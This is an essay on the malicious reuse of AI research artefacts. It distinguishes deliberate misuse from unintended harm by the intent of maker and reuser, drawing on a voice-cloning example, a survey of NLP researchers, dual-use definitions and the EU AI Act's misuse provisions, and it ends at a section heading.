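# Anticipating the Malicious Reuse of AI Research: How Intent Separates Misuse from Unintended Harm

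## What malicious reuse means, and whose intent counts

Malicious reuse occurs when a third party, the reuser, takes an artefact that its maker released without any harmful aim and uses it to cause harm on purpose. An artefact is anything a project releases that others can use, such as a trained model, dataset, code or method. AI researchers publish artefacts so that others can check their results and build on them. Once an artefact is public, its maker has little say over who uses it. Most people who use it have ordinary purposes, but a few want to cheat, hurt or silence someone.

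Released research also causes harm that nobody wanted, as when a medical chatbot gives a wrong answer and a patient acts on it. Intent separates such an accident from malicious reuse. Both can involve the same model and even the same injury, but a maker needs different evidence to predict each, and people assign blame differently afterwards. Intent is hard to define even when only one person is involved, and here there are at least two, who usually never meet.

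### One voice model, four combinations

A university group might build a voice-cloning model for people who have lost their speech to disease or throat surgery. Using a few minutes of a patient's old recordings, the model speaks whatever the patient types in their former voice. The group puts the model online for free, with instructions. The harms that could follow can be classified by what the maker and the reuser each intended.

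| | Reuser means no harm | Reuser means harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker means no harm** | *Unintended harm.* The model garbles a drug dose while a patient is phoning a pharmacy. | *Malicious reuse.* A fraudster clones a young man's voice from a video and phones his grandmother for money. |
| **Maker means harm** | *A trap.* The maker has hidden code in the release that steals recordings, and a hospital installs it in good faith. | *A shared purpose.* The maker builds the model for fraudsters, and fraudsters use it. |

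The same file can produce both outcomes in the upper row, so inspecting the model cannot distinguish them. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel (2024) draws a similar grid that pairs researchers with non-researchers, each either benevolent or malevolent. Hähnel calls the mixed pairings "highly problematic" and the matched ones uncontroversial, but has in mind parties who deal with each other and have obligations to each other. A free download creates hardly any such relationship, and the voice group may never learn that the fraudster exists.

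People have already used fake voices in this way. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, describe an AI-generated recording that surfaced in the last days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, after the pre-election media silence had begun. In it, the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He denied that it was genuine, but the clip went viral and he lost. Researchers still dispute whether it changed the result, but the answer doesn't affect where the case belongs in the table. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) requires that any sound definition of intent not depend on success, so a fraudster whose victim hangs up has still reused the model maliciously.

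### Intended, foreseen, foreseeable

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans, which gives a practical way to find out what somebody intends. He compares two wartime bombers in a passage reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Terror Bomber attacks a school to kill the children and frighten the population. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door. Both expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber's plan depends on their deaths. *Contrastive Intentions* (Peet, 2023) lists three features that Bratman attributes to an intention: it requires the agent to work out how to achieve it, rules out conflicting options, and usually leads the agent to try. If someone evacuated the school that morning, Terror Bomber would have to revise the plan, whereas Strategic Bomber would be relieved.

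Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, expresses the same idea by asking whether the action would have failed, at least in part, if the effect had not occurred. He applies this test to Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his Fenian friends and killed twelve people living nearby. The court convicted Barrett of murder because he must have known that deaths were likely. Duff thinks Barrett did not intend the deaths, because a blast that killed nobody would have served his purpose just as well.

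*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intent formally. An agent who does *a* intends the outcome *o* if some other action *a′* would have been just as good for the agent, had *a′* been guaranteed to cause *o* too. In the fraudster's case, *a* is the phone call and *o* is the grandmother's bank transfer. If doing nothing were certain to produce the transfer, it would suit the fraudster at least as well, so the fraudster intends the transfer. In the voice group's case, *a* is releasing the model and *o* is the fraud. If the group withheld the model and the fraud were guaranteed to happen anyway, the group would be much worse off, because no patient would get a voice. The group therefore does not intend the fraud, even if it clearly foresees it.

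Some reusers are harder to classify. An advertiser clones a dead singer's voice, knowing that this will distress the family but preferring that it didn't. The distress is a side effect under the failure test. Even the fraudster could plead that his plan required only a gain and that the grandmother's loss was incidental, since he wouldn't object if her bank refunded her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* calls this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so closely tied to the agent's means that it seems absurd to call them unintended, but philosophers have not agreed on a rule for identifying them. It is sensible to describe the means of fraud honestly: the fraudster planned to take her money, and taking it is the harm. The advertiser's plan includes no such step, so on a strict reading he belongs in the left-hand column.

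One could instead widen the notion of intent. Jeremy Bentham called an expected side effect "obliquely" intentional, and *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* reports that the law treats side effects as intended if they were extremely likely. This wider notion would cover the advertiser, but it could also cover the maker. Suppose that one downloader in 10,000 is a fraudster and that 50,000 people download the voice model. The chance that at least one of them is a fraudster is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, which is over 99 per cent. The maker of almost any popular release would then have "intended" crime, and the two rows of the table would no longer be distinct.

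Duff offers a better way to hold makers to account. On this view, people are answerable for a foreseen effect when it gave them a reason not to act, whether or not producing it was their aim. Likely fraud is a reason not to release the voice model, so the group must explain why the benefit to patients outweighed it. The group's case still differs from Barrett's, because he set off his own bomb, while the fraud depends on a stranger's decision. But the group must give that explanation even if it meant well. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes a similar point about double effect, the doctrine that a harm one may not cause as a means is sometimes permissible as a side effect. The good must be in proportion to the harm, and the agent must look for a less harmful way to achieve it, such as giving the model only to speech clinics, so showing that the harm was merely foreseen is not enough.

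The phrase "unintended consequences" can mislead, because people often take "unintended" to mean "unexpected". A doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects anticipates and weighs them but doesn't intend them. Strategic Bomber also foresees harm without intending it, as does a maker who writes a paragraph on possible fraud and then publishes.

An email or a draft can prove that someone foresaw a harm. Calling a harm foreseeable is a judgement that a reasonable person in the maker's position could have expected it, even if the makers never thought about it. Lawmakers use this standard, as in the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the European Union's AI Act. How much was foreseeable depends on how specifically the harm is described. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, observe that the general scenarios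 of misuse in their field are already known, but the likelihood of any one of them is much harder to settle. The voice group could have foreseen that someone would use cloned voices for fraud, but may not have been able to foresee which fraud, how often or against whom.

Hindsight makes judgements of intent less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people were more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapproved of the result. If a model is used in a notorious crime, people will therefore tend to think its maker intended more than the evidence shows, so records from before the release are better evidence of intent than opinions formed after it.

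### Why the two risks need different arithmetic

Suppose the voice group wants to put a number on each kind of harm before it publishes. For accidents, it can imagine drawing one use at random from everything that ordinary users do with the model. Let *u* stand for a use, such as reading out a shopping list or phoning a pharmacy. Let P(*u*) be the probability that the draw lands on that use, and h(*u*) the average harm that the use causes, in euros. The expected harm of one ordinary use is

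Σ P(*u*) · h(*u*), summed over all uses *u*.

A trial with typical users gives a good estimate of the average cost of errors per use. To take invented figures, suppose patients speak 10,000 sentences through the model, the model garbles a drug dose in 20 of them, and each garbled dose costs 500 euros to correct. The average cost is then 20 × 500 / 10,000, or one euro per use. A longer trial would make the estimate more precise.

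For malicious reuse, let *a* stand for a hostile actor and P(*a*) for the probability that this actor takes up the model. Write *u*∗ₐ for the use that actor *a* selects, out of all the uses open to that actor, because it best serves the actor's aim. As before, h is the harm that a use causes, here counted over the actor's whole campaign. The expected harm is

Σ P(*a*) · h(*u*∗ₐ), summed over all hostile actors *a*.

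The probabilities P(*a*) need not add up to one, because several actors may attack, or none. The result is a total for some period, so the accident figure must be multiplied by the number of ordinary uses in that period before the two can be compared. The star marks a choice that the actor makes according to his own goals. A fraudster looks for the option that brings in the most money, which need not be the most harmful one, and a propagandist with the same model would choose something else.

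If ten fraudsters each have a 5 per cent chance of adopting the model, and the best scheme open to each would cost victims 200,000 euros, the expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × 200,000, or 100,000 euros. The patient trial provides almost no evidence about that figure. Every patient uploaded their own voice, so the trial recorded no case of anyone cloning a stranger. If the 10,000 sentences are treated as independent draws, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that ordinary users clone strangers in fewer than about 3 uses in 10,000. That bound does not apply to fraudsters, who clone a stranger every time. A trial ten times as large with the same result would lower the bound to about 3 in 100,000, but the expected loss from fraud would still be 100,000 euros.

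Safeguards also affect accidents and misuse differently. If the group fixes the garbled doses, the expected harm from accidents falls by the full amount those errors contributed. If it changes the model to require a spoken statement of consent before cloning a voice, the fraudster looks for the next-best scheme, perhaps splicing the statement together from old recordings or deleting the check from the downloaded code. The expected harm from misuse then falls only by the difference between the best scheme and the next best, which may be small.

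Evidence about malicious reuse has to come from people who deliberately look for the worst uses and from knowledge of real attackers. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) recommend that developers invite outside "red teams" to probe a model before release, but warn against expecting these assessments to be complete. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) have gone furthest in quantifying the risk, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They break the risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. When nine security experts estimated these factors for one scenario, they disagreed much more about how AI would affect the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about how it would affect the chance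 of success. In the notation above, the unknowns are mostly P(*a*) and h, which cannot be learned by testing the model. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

Voice fraud existed before this model, and attackers would have stolen some of the 200,000 euros without it. The harm equation for cyber misuse in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the existing volume of attacks from the volume that AI adds. A maker deciding whether to release a model needs to know the added volume.

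### What people have meant by "dual use"

Most of the older literature discusses these problems under the name "dual use", but writers have defined the term differently depending on whose intent they count, if they count anyone's.

In export control, "dual use" means that a thing has both civilian and military uses. Boulanin and colleagues trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. The EU's 2021 export regulation, which Hähnel quotes, covers items, including software, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". This definition doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The voice model might well qualify, because an army could use it to fake an enemy officer's orders or give it to soldiers with throat wounds. The telephone fraud would fall outside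 the definition because it is an entirely civilian crime.

A broader usage covers any technology that can be used for good or bad purposes. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, object that this includes kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes, though no one thinks of blaming their manufacturers. They prefer a life sciences definition from the US National Research Council's Fink Report of 2004, which covers research that "could reasonably" lead to results that others might directly divert, or that might threaten public health, the environment or national security. This standard is based on foreseeable results, so research can meet it before anyone has formed a bad intention.

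Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, brought the term into the study of language software. Under the heading of dual use, they discuss the "unintended consequences of research", harms that follow even when researchers "do not intend any harm". Better language analysis, for example, improves educational software but can entrench the idea that non-standard speech is wrong, a side effect that no one need intend. In their other examples, someone intends the result, even though the researcher does not. Software that identifies authors by their style can settle who wrote a historical text but can also unmask a political dissident, methods for decoding slang can help a censor, and techniques that detect fake reviews can also write them. Hovy and Spruit recognise this, since they urge their colleagues to notice how "other people appropriate" the technology.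 But the phrase "unintended consequences" leaves out the other person's purpose, which is central to a definition written for a 2023 survey of language researchers.

By contrast, Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and exclude accidents and incompetent use. Their definition therefore covers the call to the grandmother but not the garbled dose. It does not depend on the maker's intent, so fraudsters' use of a cloning tool built for them also counts. Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as an actor deliberately using a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. This definition excludes fraud committed with the purpose-built tool, because its creators intended it. Malicious reuse is narrower than either definition because it requires that the reuser intends harm and that the maker did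 not.

The definitions also classify real cases differently. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, has publicly opposed any use of its products as weapons, but fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. Boulanin and colleagues list this as misuse, which follows from the company's objection. Righetti and Boulanin caution elsewhere that military use is not necessarily misuse or harmful use, and a Ukrainian soldier defending a town would agree. Whether it is misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition depends on whether the outcome was harmful, and they concede that this judgement is "value-laden" and that misuse is a political concept. They therefore keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful, which include defrauding a grandmother but not flying a drone over a battlefield.

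## A definition built on intent: the 2023 survey of language researchers

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) proposed defining dual use in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, as "the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful ...". This definition depends on the intentions of both the original developer and the person who reuses the work. Kaffee and colleagues thought that the European Union's civil-and-military test covered only some language projects and that Hovy and Spruit's definition missed malicious reuse. Ethics boards did not fill the gap either, because they mostly examine how a study affects its own participants.

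Before settling on this wording, the team showed NLP researchers a draft that applied the term to any task that someone could intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose. Fifty-six per cent accepted it, but most respondents also found it too vague. They wanted to know what counted as a "task" and as "harmful", and asked the team to consider the power relations involved.

Besides replacing the vague words, the revision shifted the definition from what a task makes possible to what a person does. Under a literal reading of the final wording, no artefact is dual use on the day of its release, because nobody has reused it yet. At that point its maker can only estimate whether anyone will, and the definition alone is not enough to make that estimate.

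### Violence, sanction and two exclusions

Kaffee and colleagues describe harm as negative effects that members of a group perceive, with particular attention to marginalised groups. Citing Michel Foucault and Jeremy Bentham, they then distinguish sanctions from violence. A *sanction* is violence that the holders of power consider justified, such as a government's penalty for breaking its rules on technology. *Violence* in the narrower sense is harm "without leave", and their definition concentrates on that. For example, a regulator might run a text classifier over a company's emails, find evidence of price-fixing and fine the company. The regulator intends the fine to hurt the company, but few people would call this malicious reuse.

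They also exclude secondary harm that nobody intends, such as gender bias in machine translation. A translation system may turn a gender-neutral sentence about a doctor into one about a man because its training texts mostly describe male doctors. And they exclude artefacts whose *primary* use is malicious or harmful. Their example is software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, which they consider harmful in its intended use.

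This last exclusion fits poorly with the definition, which depends on the maker's intent, not on how harmful the result is. A well-meaning group might build a tool that predicts reoffending, hoping to get low-risk prisoners released sooner. If a blackmailer then searches the group's dataset for former prisoners who now have good jobs, he has maliciously reused an artefact that its makers developed without harmful intent. The exclusion would still remove his case. It makes more sense if it removes only the harm that the tool causes in ordinary use.

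People also disagree about which primary uses are harmful. For this exclusion the team cites *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020), which discusses a model that predicts charges and prison terms from Chinese court records. Leins and colleagues thought the main questions were how much weight judges should give such a model and what biases it had learned, rather than dual use. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021) replied in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* that the critics had overestimated the danger. They saw no evidence of "a serious standing intention" among the Chinese authorities to let an algorithm decide cases, and they placed the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the research. They admitted that they were not experts on China. Their demand for evidence about a real actor's intentions is reasonable, but it favours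 governments that keep their plans secret.

### What 48 researchers reported

The survey ran from April to the end of June 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release. Kaffee and colleagues advertised it on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed all 23 questions, and most of the others stopped after the opening questions about themselves. Nearly two thirds of the 48 worked in universities, and doctoral students were the largest group.

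Among these respondents, 77 per cent called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. They considered it mostly while developing an idea or writing a paper, and less after submission and publication, when strangers can get the artefact. Asked what they did to limit misuse, 31.8 per cent said they did nothing. The most common precaution, at 22.7 per cent, was to choose tasks that seemed safe, which one respondent described as "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful". Neither percentage is possible with 48 respondents, though both would fit a base of 44. Others wrote ethics statements or restricted access. Of these precautions, only restricting access makes reuse harder, and it does so for legitimate users too.

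Respondents also listed harmful uses for each task they worked on and rated the task's vulnerability from 1 to 5. They often named surveillance by governments or companies, the oppression of social groups, and deliberate manipulation such as disinformation. Average ratings ranged from 2.7 for information retrieval and text mining to 4.3 for applied language software. Ethics research scored 4.1, partly because respondents feared "ethics washing", in which a company uses such research to look responsible. Some of these averages may be based on as few as three answers, so their order means little.

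The sample limits the other results too. Even in a random sample of 48, a figure of 56 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 points each way, so support for the draft could easily have been below half. This sample was not random. Only three respondents worked in Asia and one in Africa, and the team restricts its conclusions to Europe and North America. Although one person who finished the survey commented "Please don't ruin science," the team also suspects that people who already cared about misuse were more likely to finish.

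If the team is right about that, 77 per cent probably overstates the field's concern. The 31.8 per cent is harder to dismiss, because it comes from people who cared enough to complete a survey on the subject. In an earlier general survey of the field, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a larger group took a stricter position in principle, with 59 per cent agreeing that it is unethical to build and release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways.

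Later studies found the same gap between concern and action by reading papers, which avoids relying on volunteers. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. It found that 31 acknowledged dual use, but 77 per cent of those 31 reported no concrete countermeasure. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against language models and defences against them. Only 37 per cent mentioned misuse, and 41 of the 80 contained no discussion of ethics. Some researchers may have taken precautions that they did not write down. Still, one would expect security researchers to do better than the rest of the field, because their work involves thinking about attackers.

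### Eight questions for makers

Kaffee and colleagues turned the respondents' worries into a checklist that makers can go through when planning a project and again before publishing. They wanted conferences to add it to their existing ethics forms.

| | What the maker has to answer | What the answer concerns |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Did you state the intended use of your artefacts? | The maker's purpose |
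| C2 | Could companies or government bodies use them for surveillance? | Possible uses |
| C3 | Could they have a military application? | Possible uses |
| C4 | Could someone use them to harm or oppress any group, particularly a marginalised one? | Possible uses |
| C5 | Could someone use them to manipulate people intentionally, for instance by spreading disinformation? | Possible uses, and an intention to manipulate |
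| C6 | Did you draw on your institution's resources, or others, to limit misuse? | Precautions |
| C7 | Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse? | Precautions |
| C8 | Did your institution's ethics board review the artefacts for dual use and approve them? | Precautions |

Respondents had also mentioned crime, but the team left it out because they thought it was too broad and that the other questions could cover it. A maker who worries about telephone fraud would therefore have to raise it under C4 or C5.

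The reuser's intent is central to the definition but almost absent from the checklist. C2 and C3 do not mention it. The phrase "used to harm" in C4 may imply a purpose, but a maker could also answer yes because a careless employer might reject good applicants with the software. Only C5 contains the word "intentionally", and there it applies to manipulation, which need not be malicious. An anti-smoking campaign, for example, may deliberately play on people's fears.

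The checklist therefore covers much more than the definition. For example, volunteers might build a translation model for refugees. Police could use it to read intercepted messages, an army to question prisoners, traffickers to write to their victims, and a foreign government to translate its propaganda. The volunteers would have to answer yes to C2, C3, C4 and C5, as would someone who deliberately built a tool for propaganda. Lent and colleagues make this complaint about their own field, where the answer to C3, C4 and C5 will typically be yes.

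The checklist's breadth is defensible. On the day of release, the maker doesn't know who the reusers will be and so can't answer a question about their intent, but can at least think about possible uses. Kaffee and colleagues call the checklist a starting point. After four yeses, though, the volunteers need a way to tell serious possibilities from remote ones. Forge (2010), in *A note on the definition of “dual use”*, argued that classification should take account of people's actual capacity and willingness to use a thing for bad ends, and not the mere possibility. That suggests following each yes by asking who would want to use the work that way and whether they could.

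Without such a follow-up, long lists of possibilities tend to exhaust people. American biosecurity advisers once asked biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that the advice entered policy documents but had little lasting effect on science, partly because working scientists could not apply such language.

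The forms that NLP researchers fill in today use an even broader definition of dual use. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which authors complete when they submit papers to the field's main reviewing system, has one question about risks. Its guidance groups malicious and unintended harm together, and describes dual use as including harm from correct use, from wrong results and from "(intentional or unintentional) misuse". ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines dual use as any issue with a project's "intended or potential applications". The narrower definition has some followers, and *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024) directs people who study large language models to both that definition and the checklist. But in an NLP review today, "dual use" may well refer to an unintended harm such as biased translation.

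### Three hard cases

A ministry in a country where criticising the government is a crime downloads a classifier that its makers trained to sort forum posts by topic. It uses the classifier to find critics, and the courts send them to prison. The ministry clearly intends this by Duff's test, because its plan would have failed if the critics had stayed free. Yet imprisonment counts as a sanction, because those in power consider it justified, and the definition of harm focuses on violence instead. On this reading, a government could make malicious reuse acceptable by passing a law.

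Kaffee and colleagues probably did not want that result. They tie harm to what the affected group perceives, and the imprisoned critics would certainly perceive harm. C2 names government surveillance, and they recommend a type of ethics board whose designers cited mass surveillance by an authoritarian state as an example of dual use. The definition would be more consistent if "leave" had to come from a standard the ministry cannot rewrite, such as international human rights law.

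Tsarapatsanis and Aletras would ask whose standard that is, because they warn against treating local norms, often Western ones, as binding on researchers everywhere. Their warning is reasonable for data protection and privacy, where even democracies differ. In France, anyone who analyses judges' decisions by algorithm can face up to five years in prison, while American researchers do it routinely. The warning is much weaker as a defence of jailing people for their opinions.

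Suppose a private citizen who hates online bullies uses software that identifies authors by their writing style to work out who is behind several abusive accounts. He publishes their names so that their employers will dismiss them, and he thinks they deserve it. "Malicious" is better defined as requiring only that he aims at harm, because requiring ill will or a sense of doing wrong would exclude him and almost every terrorist. By that standard he is malicious, since he holds no office and acts without authorization. Uncomfortably, the ministry also uses language software to identify people and punish them for what they wrote, and the definition treats the two differently mainly because the ministry has official approval.

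A reckless reuser knows about a serious risk and goes ahead without good reason. Kaffee and colleagues describe a possible example in their introduction, where an online mental health company used ChatGPT to respond to people who had come for help, raising concerns about consent and vulnerable users. They call this "misuse", but nothing in their account suggests that the company wanted to hurt anyone, and its plan would have failed if a patient got worse. The case is therefore not malicious reuse by their own definition. The definition seems right here, and the introduction's wording too loose. The company may deserve blame, but it has a reputation and customers to lose, so warnings and liability can change its behaviour, whereas they rarely change a fraudster's.

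### Objections to asking about intent

Before the survey, Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, warned against simply sorting people by good and bad intentions. He argues that an intention is bad only from the standpoint of some ethical theory, and that bad intentions are largely products of people's situations. If so, a definition based on malice assumes a moral theory without stating it. But Hagendorff also relies on the idea of bad intentions. A "fundamental premise" of his paper is that some people will always have "clearly malign motives" and will exploit whatever is technically possible, and he wants this premise to guide decisions about what to publish.

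Büscher and Kusche (2025) offer a way around the difficulty in *Monitoring new and emerging technologies in order to prevent extremism*. They say that intention is always something observers attribute to a person, and that observers can attribute an intention to cause harm without judging the motives behind it. People can agree that the man who exposed the bullies was trying to get them dismissed and still argue about whether they deserved it. This makes intent a more factual matter, but the moral question remains, since the Ukrainian soldier with an armed drone also means to harm. The disagreement is now about the harm rather than the reuser's intention, and people can at least discuss harm in terms of law and rights.

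Grinbaum and Adomaitis would replace the test of malice with one of scale. They suggest, as one possible criterion, that a technology is dual use if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through "malevolent or negligent use". This covers the reckless company if it has enough patients, and it excludes kitchen knives. A public health official has reason to favor this criterion, because an epidemic is just as deadly if the virus was released by accident. But it would ignore a stalker who torments one person with a voice model. It also combines intentional and unintentional harm, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis later separate when they recommend testing AI models with standard benchmarks for "intentional abuse" and independent human testers for "unintentional harm".

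*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) shows how much a broad definition of dual use covers. Van Miltenburg surveyed 23 members of a special interest group whose mailing list has between 400 and 500 subscribers. In a footnote, he compares the definition in *Thorny Roses* with Hovy and Spruit's and chooses the broader one. His list of dual use issues therefore includes scams, impersonation and disinformation, as well as lost jobs, the energy that models consume, the decline of minority languages and patients who die because someone relied on a wrong answer. He asked respondents about "potential negative effects" without mentioning misuse, so their answers could not show which definition they preferred.

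Two of the 23 doubted that the exercise had a point. One thought the risk of malicious use wasn't specific to text generation, and the other compared the question to asking about the negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Van Miltenburg replied that academics have a privileged position and should think about how their work affects society. That is true, but it doesn't tell them which work to worry about. Forge's criterion is more helpful because it separates a hammer, which gives a fraudster very little that he lacked before, from a program that writes ten thousand personal letters, which may give him a great deal.

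Even the broad meaning of dual use has a limit that depends on intention. Van Miltenburg does not count the poor treatment of workers who rate models' answers as dual use, because researchers control it directly and could treat the workers better. He writes that calling it dual use would reduce the researchers' responsibility. So he asks whether the maker could have chosen otherwise and does not consider what the reuser wanted.

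The most recent criticism comes from bioethics. In May 2026 Williams-Jones argued in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that debates about research ethics focus too much on what researchers intend. Knowledge moves between fields and countries, people recombine it, and nobody oversees the process. Researchers influence which risks are foreseeable, funders decide what pays, and governments often regulate a technology only once it is in circulation. He would therefore ask who can notice a risk and whether they have the means to act on it.

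This is a good argument against excusing makers because they meant well, but not against asking what reusers want. Williams-Jones is writing about the researcher's intent, and anyone he wants to notice risks needs some idea of who might cause them. He also complains that critics frighten researchers into silence by using "dual use" as a moral accusation. A definition that begins by granting that the maker meant no harm should make the subject easier to raise.

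Grinbaum and Adomaitis also favour sharing responsibility among programmers, manufacturers, intermediaries and users, but they limit the maker's share. They compare it to parents' responsibility for their children, which does not cover everything a child does. Intent helps to set that limit. If a user follows the instructions and comes to harm, the maker is the obvious person to ask for an explanation. Most of the blame belongs to the criminal when a criminal deliberately defeats a safeguard, though one may still ask why the safeguard was so weak.

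### What would be lost without intent

As with the voice model, a remedy for accidents may do little against malicious reuse, and a definition that ignores intent obscures this. The text-generation respondents' proposals included more efficient models, better training data, watermarks on generated text and systems that refuse certain requests. More efficient models would save energy but also lower a spammer's costs. Better training data would reduce the errors that mislead patients but do little to stop a fraudster who is satisfied with the text he already gets. Van Miltenburg did not try to match remedies to problems, which he thought a huge undertaking, but sorting the problems by whether anyone wants the harm would be an easy first step.

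Some remedies for misuse can make unintended harm more likely. Hagendorff ranks the ways of sharing research by availability, from a bare idea through pseudocode and trained models to a finished product, and notes that code comments, exact settings and tutorials make a system easier to reproduce. The less a researcher shares, the more skill a malicious reuser needs, and since skill is scarce, fewer people can do harm. But withholding instructions may make honest users more likely to cause harm. A hospital that has the model but not the page explaining where it fails is more likely to hurt a patient. To decide whether to publish a tutorial, a maker therefore has to find out whether misuse or unintended harm is the greater danger.

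Intent also helps with forecasting. Büscher and Kusche criticise the usual idea of dual use for implying that developers can easily recognise harmful uses. Someone with a hostile purpose may see uses for a tool that its makers never considered. In 2021 they questioned specialists in extremism about new technologies in two rounds, and 17 completed both. The specialists disagreed about faked videos. One thought they would make propaganda more effective, while another pointed out that extremists already edit their videos and that their audiences know and don't mind.

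One specialist thought that Islamist terrorist groups were unlikely to use digital avatars, out of respect for their senior ideologues, but that right-wing extremists might. Nobody could have predicted the Islamists' reluctance from a list of what avatar software can do. The same specialist raised a use that the researchers had not considered, which was that extremists could use software that analyses court proceedings to search for legal loopholes that would keep them out of prison.

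## Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act and in incident records

The specialists on extremism could guess what extremists would do with a new tool because they had studied them for years. A company that sells AI software in Europe and the official who inspects it may know nothing about the people who will use it to do harm. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, therefore bases its general definition of misuse on what the company could have expected people to do, not on the reuser's intent.

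### What a provider has to expect

Under the Act, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. A *deployer* uses the system professionally. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, contains the two definitions that limit what a provider must consider. Article 3(12) defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from this purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the system's interaction with other software, including other AI systems.

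The first definition lets an inspector establish the maker's intent by reading what the maker has written about the product. If a company's website advertises face-matching software for finding lost relatives and for screening job applicants, both are intended purposes, whatever the engineers had in mind. The second definition covers carelessness as well as malice. A nurse who uses a triage system on children when its instructions limit it to adults is misusing it, even though she only wants to help them.

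These definitions matter most for *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess asylum claims. Article 9 requires the provider to estimate the risks of both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider need only consider risks it can reasonably reduce by changing the design or informing users better. Article 13 requires instructions that warn of dangerous misuse, and Article 14 requires human supervision that limits the danger when people misuse the system anyway. Article 15, which deals most directly with attackers, requires the system to withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how it behaves.

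Under Article 25, anyone who gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. For example, a firm that adapts a free chatbot to assess asylum claims would have to carry out the risk assessment itself. The rule may work for firms that expect inspectors to find them, but it does little to stop fraudsters.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. The current dates come from two law firms' guides, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and from the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

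| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text, for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The same duty for older systems, and the ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and migration |
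| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products |

DLA Piper also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Under Article 111, this is a grace period for systems already on the market. A company that sells hiring software does not have to assess foreseeable misuse until the end of 2027.

### Research and open-source releases

Much of what researchers release falls outside these duties. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. A dataset on its own is neither a system nor a model, so publishing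 one does not trigger the duty to assess misuse.

The Act might not cover the voice-cloning group at all. Its release counts as making a system available on the market only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university that posts a free model for patients can plausibly deny that. If a company did the same, Article 50 would require it to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect, even under an open-source licence. The mark might help a phone company recognise the fake call to the grandmother, but anyone who has the code can try to remove the step that adds it. Voice cloning is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company would probably not have to assess even misuse as foreseeable as that call, unless the product counted as a medical device that needs outside approval.

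The research exemption depends on the maker's purpose, which is reasonable while a model stays in the laboratory. Once the model is public, other people's purposes matter more. The exemption does not protect a company that builds a commercial product on the published model, but it leaves the researchers with no duty under the Act to consider how that company, or a malicious user, might use the model.

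### Can a deliberate crime be reasonably foreseeable?

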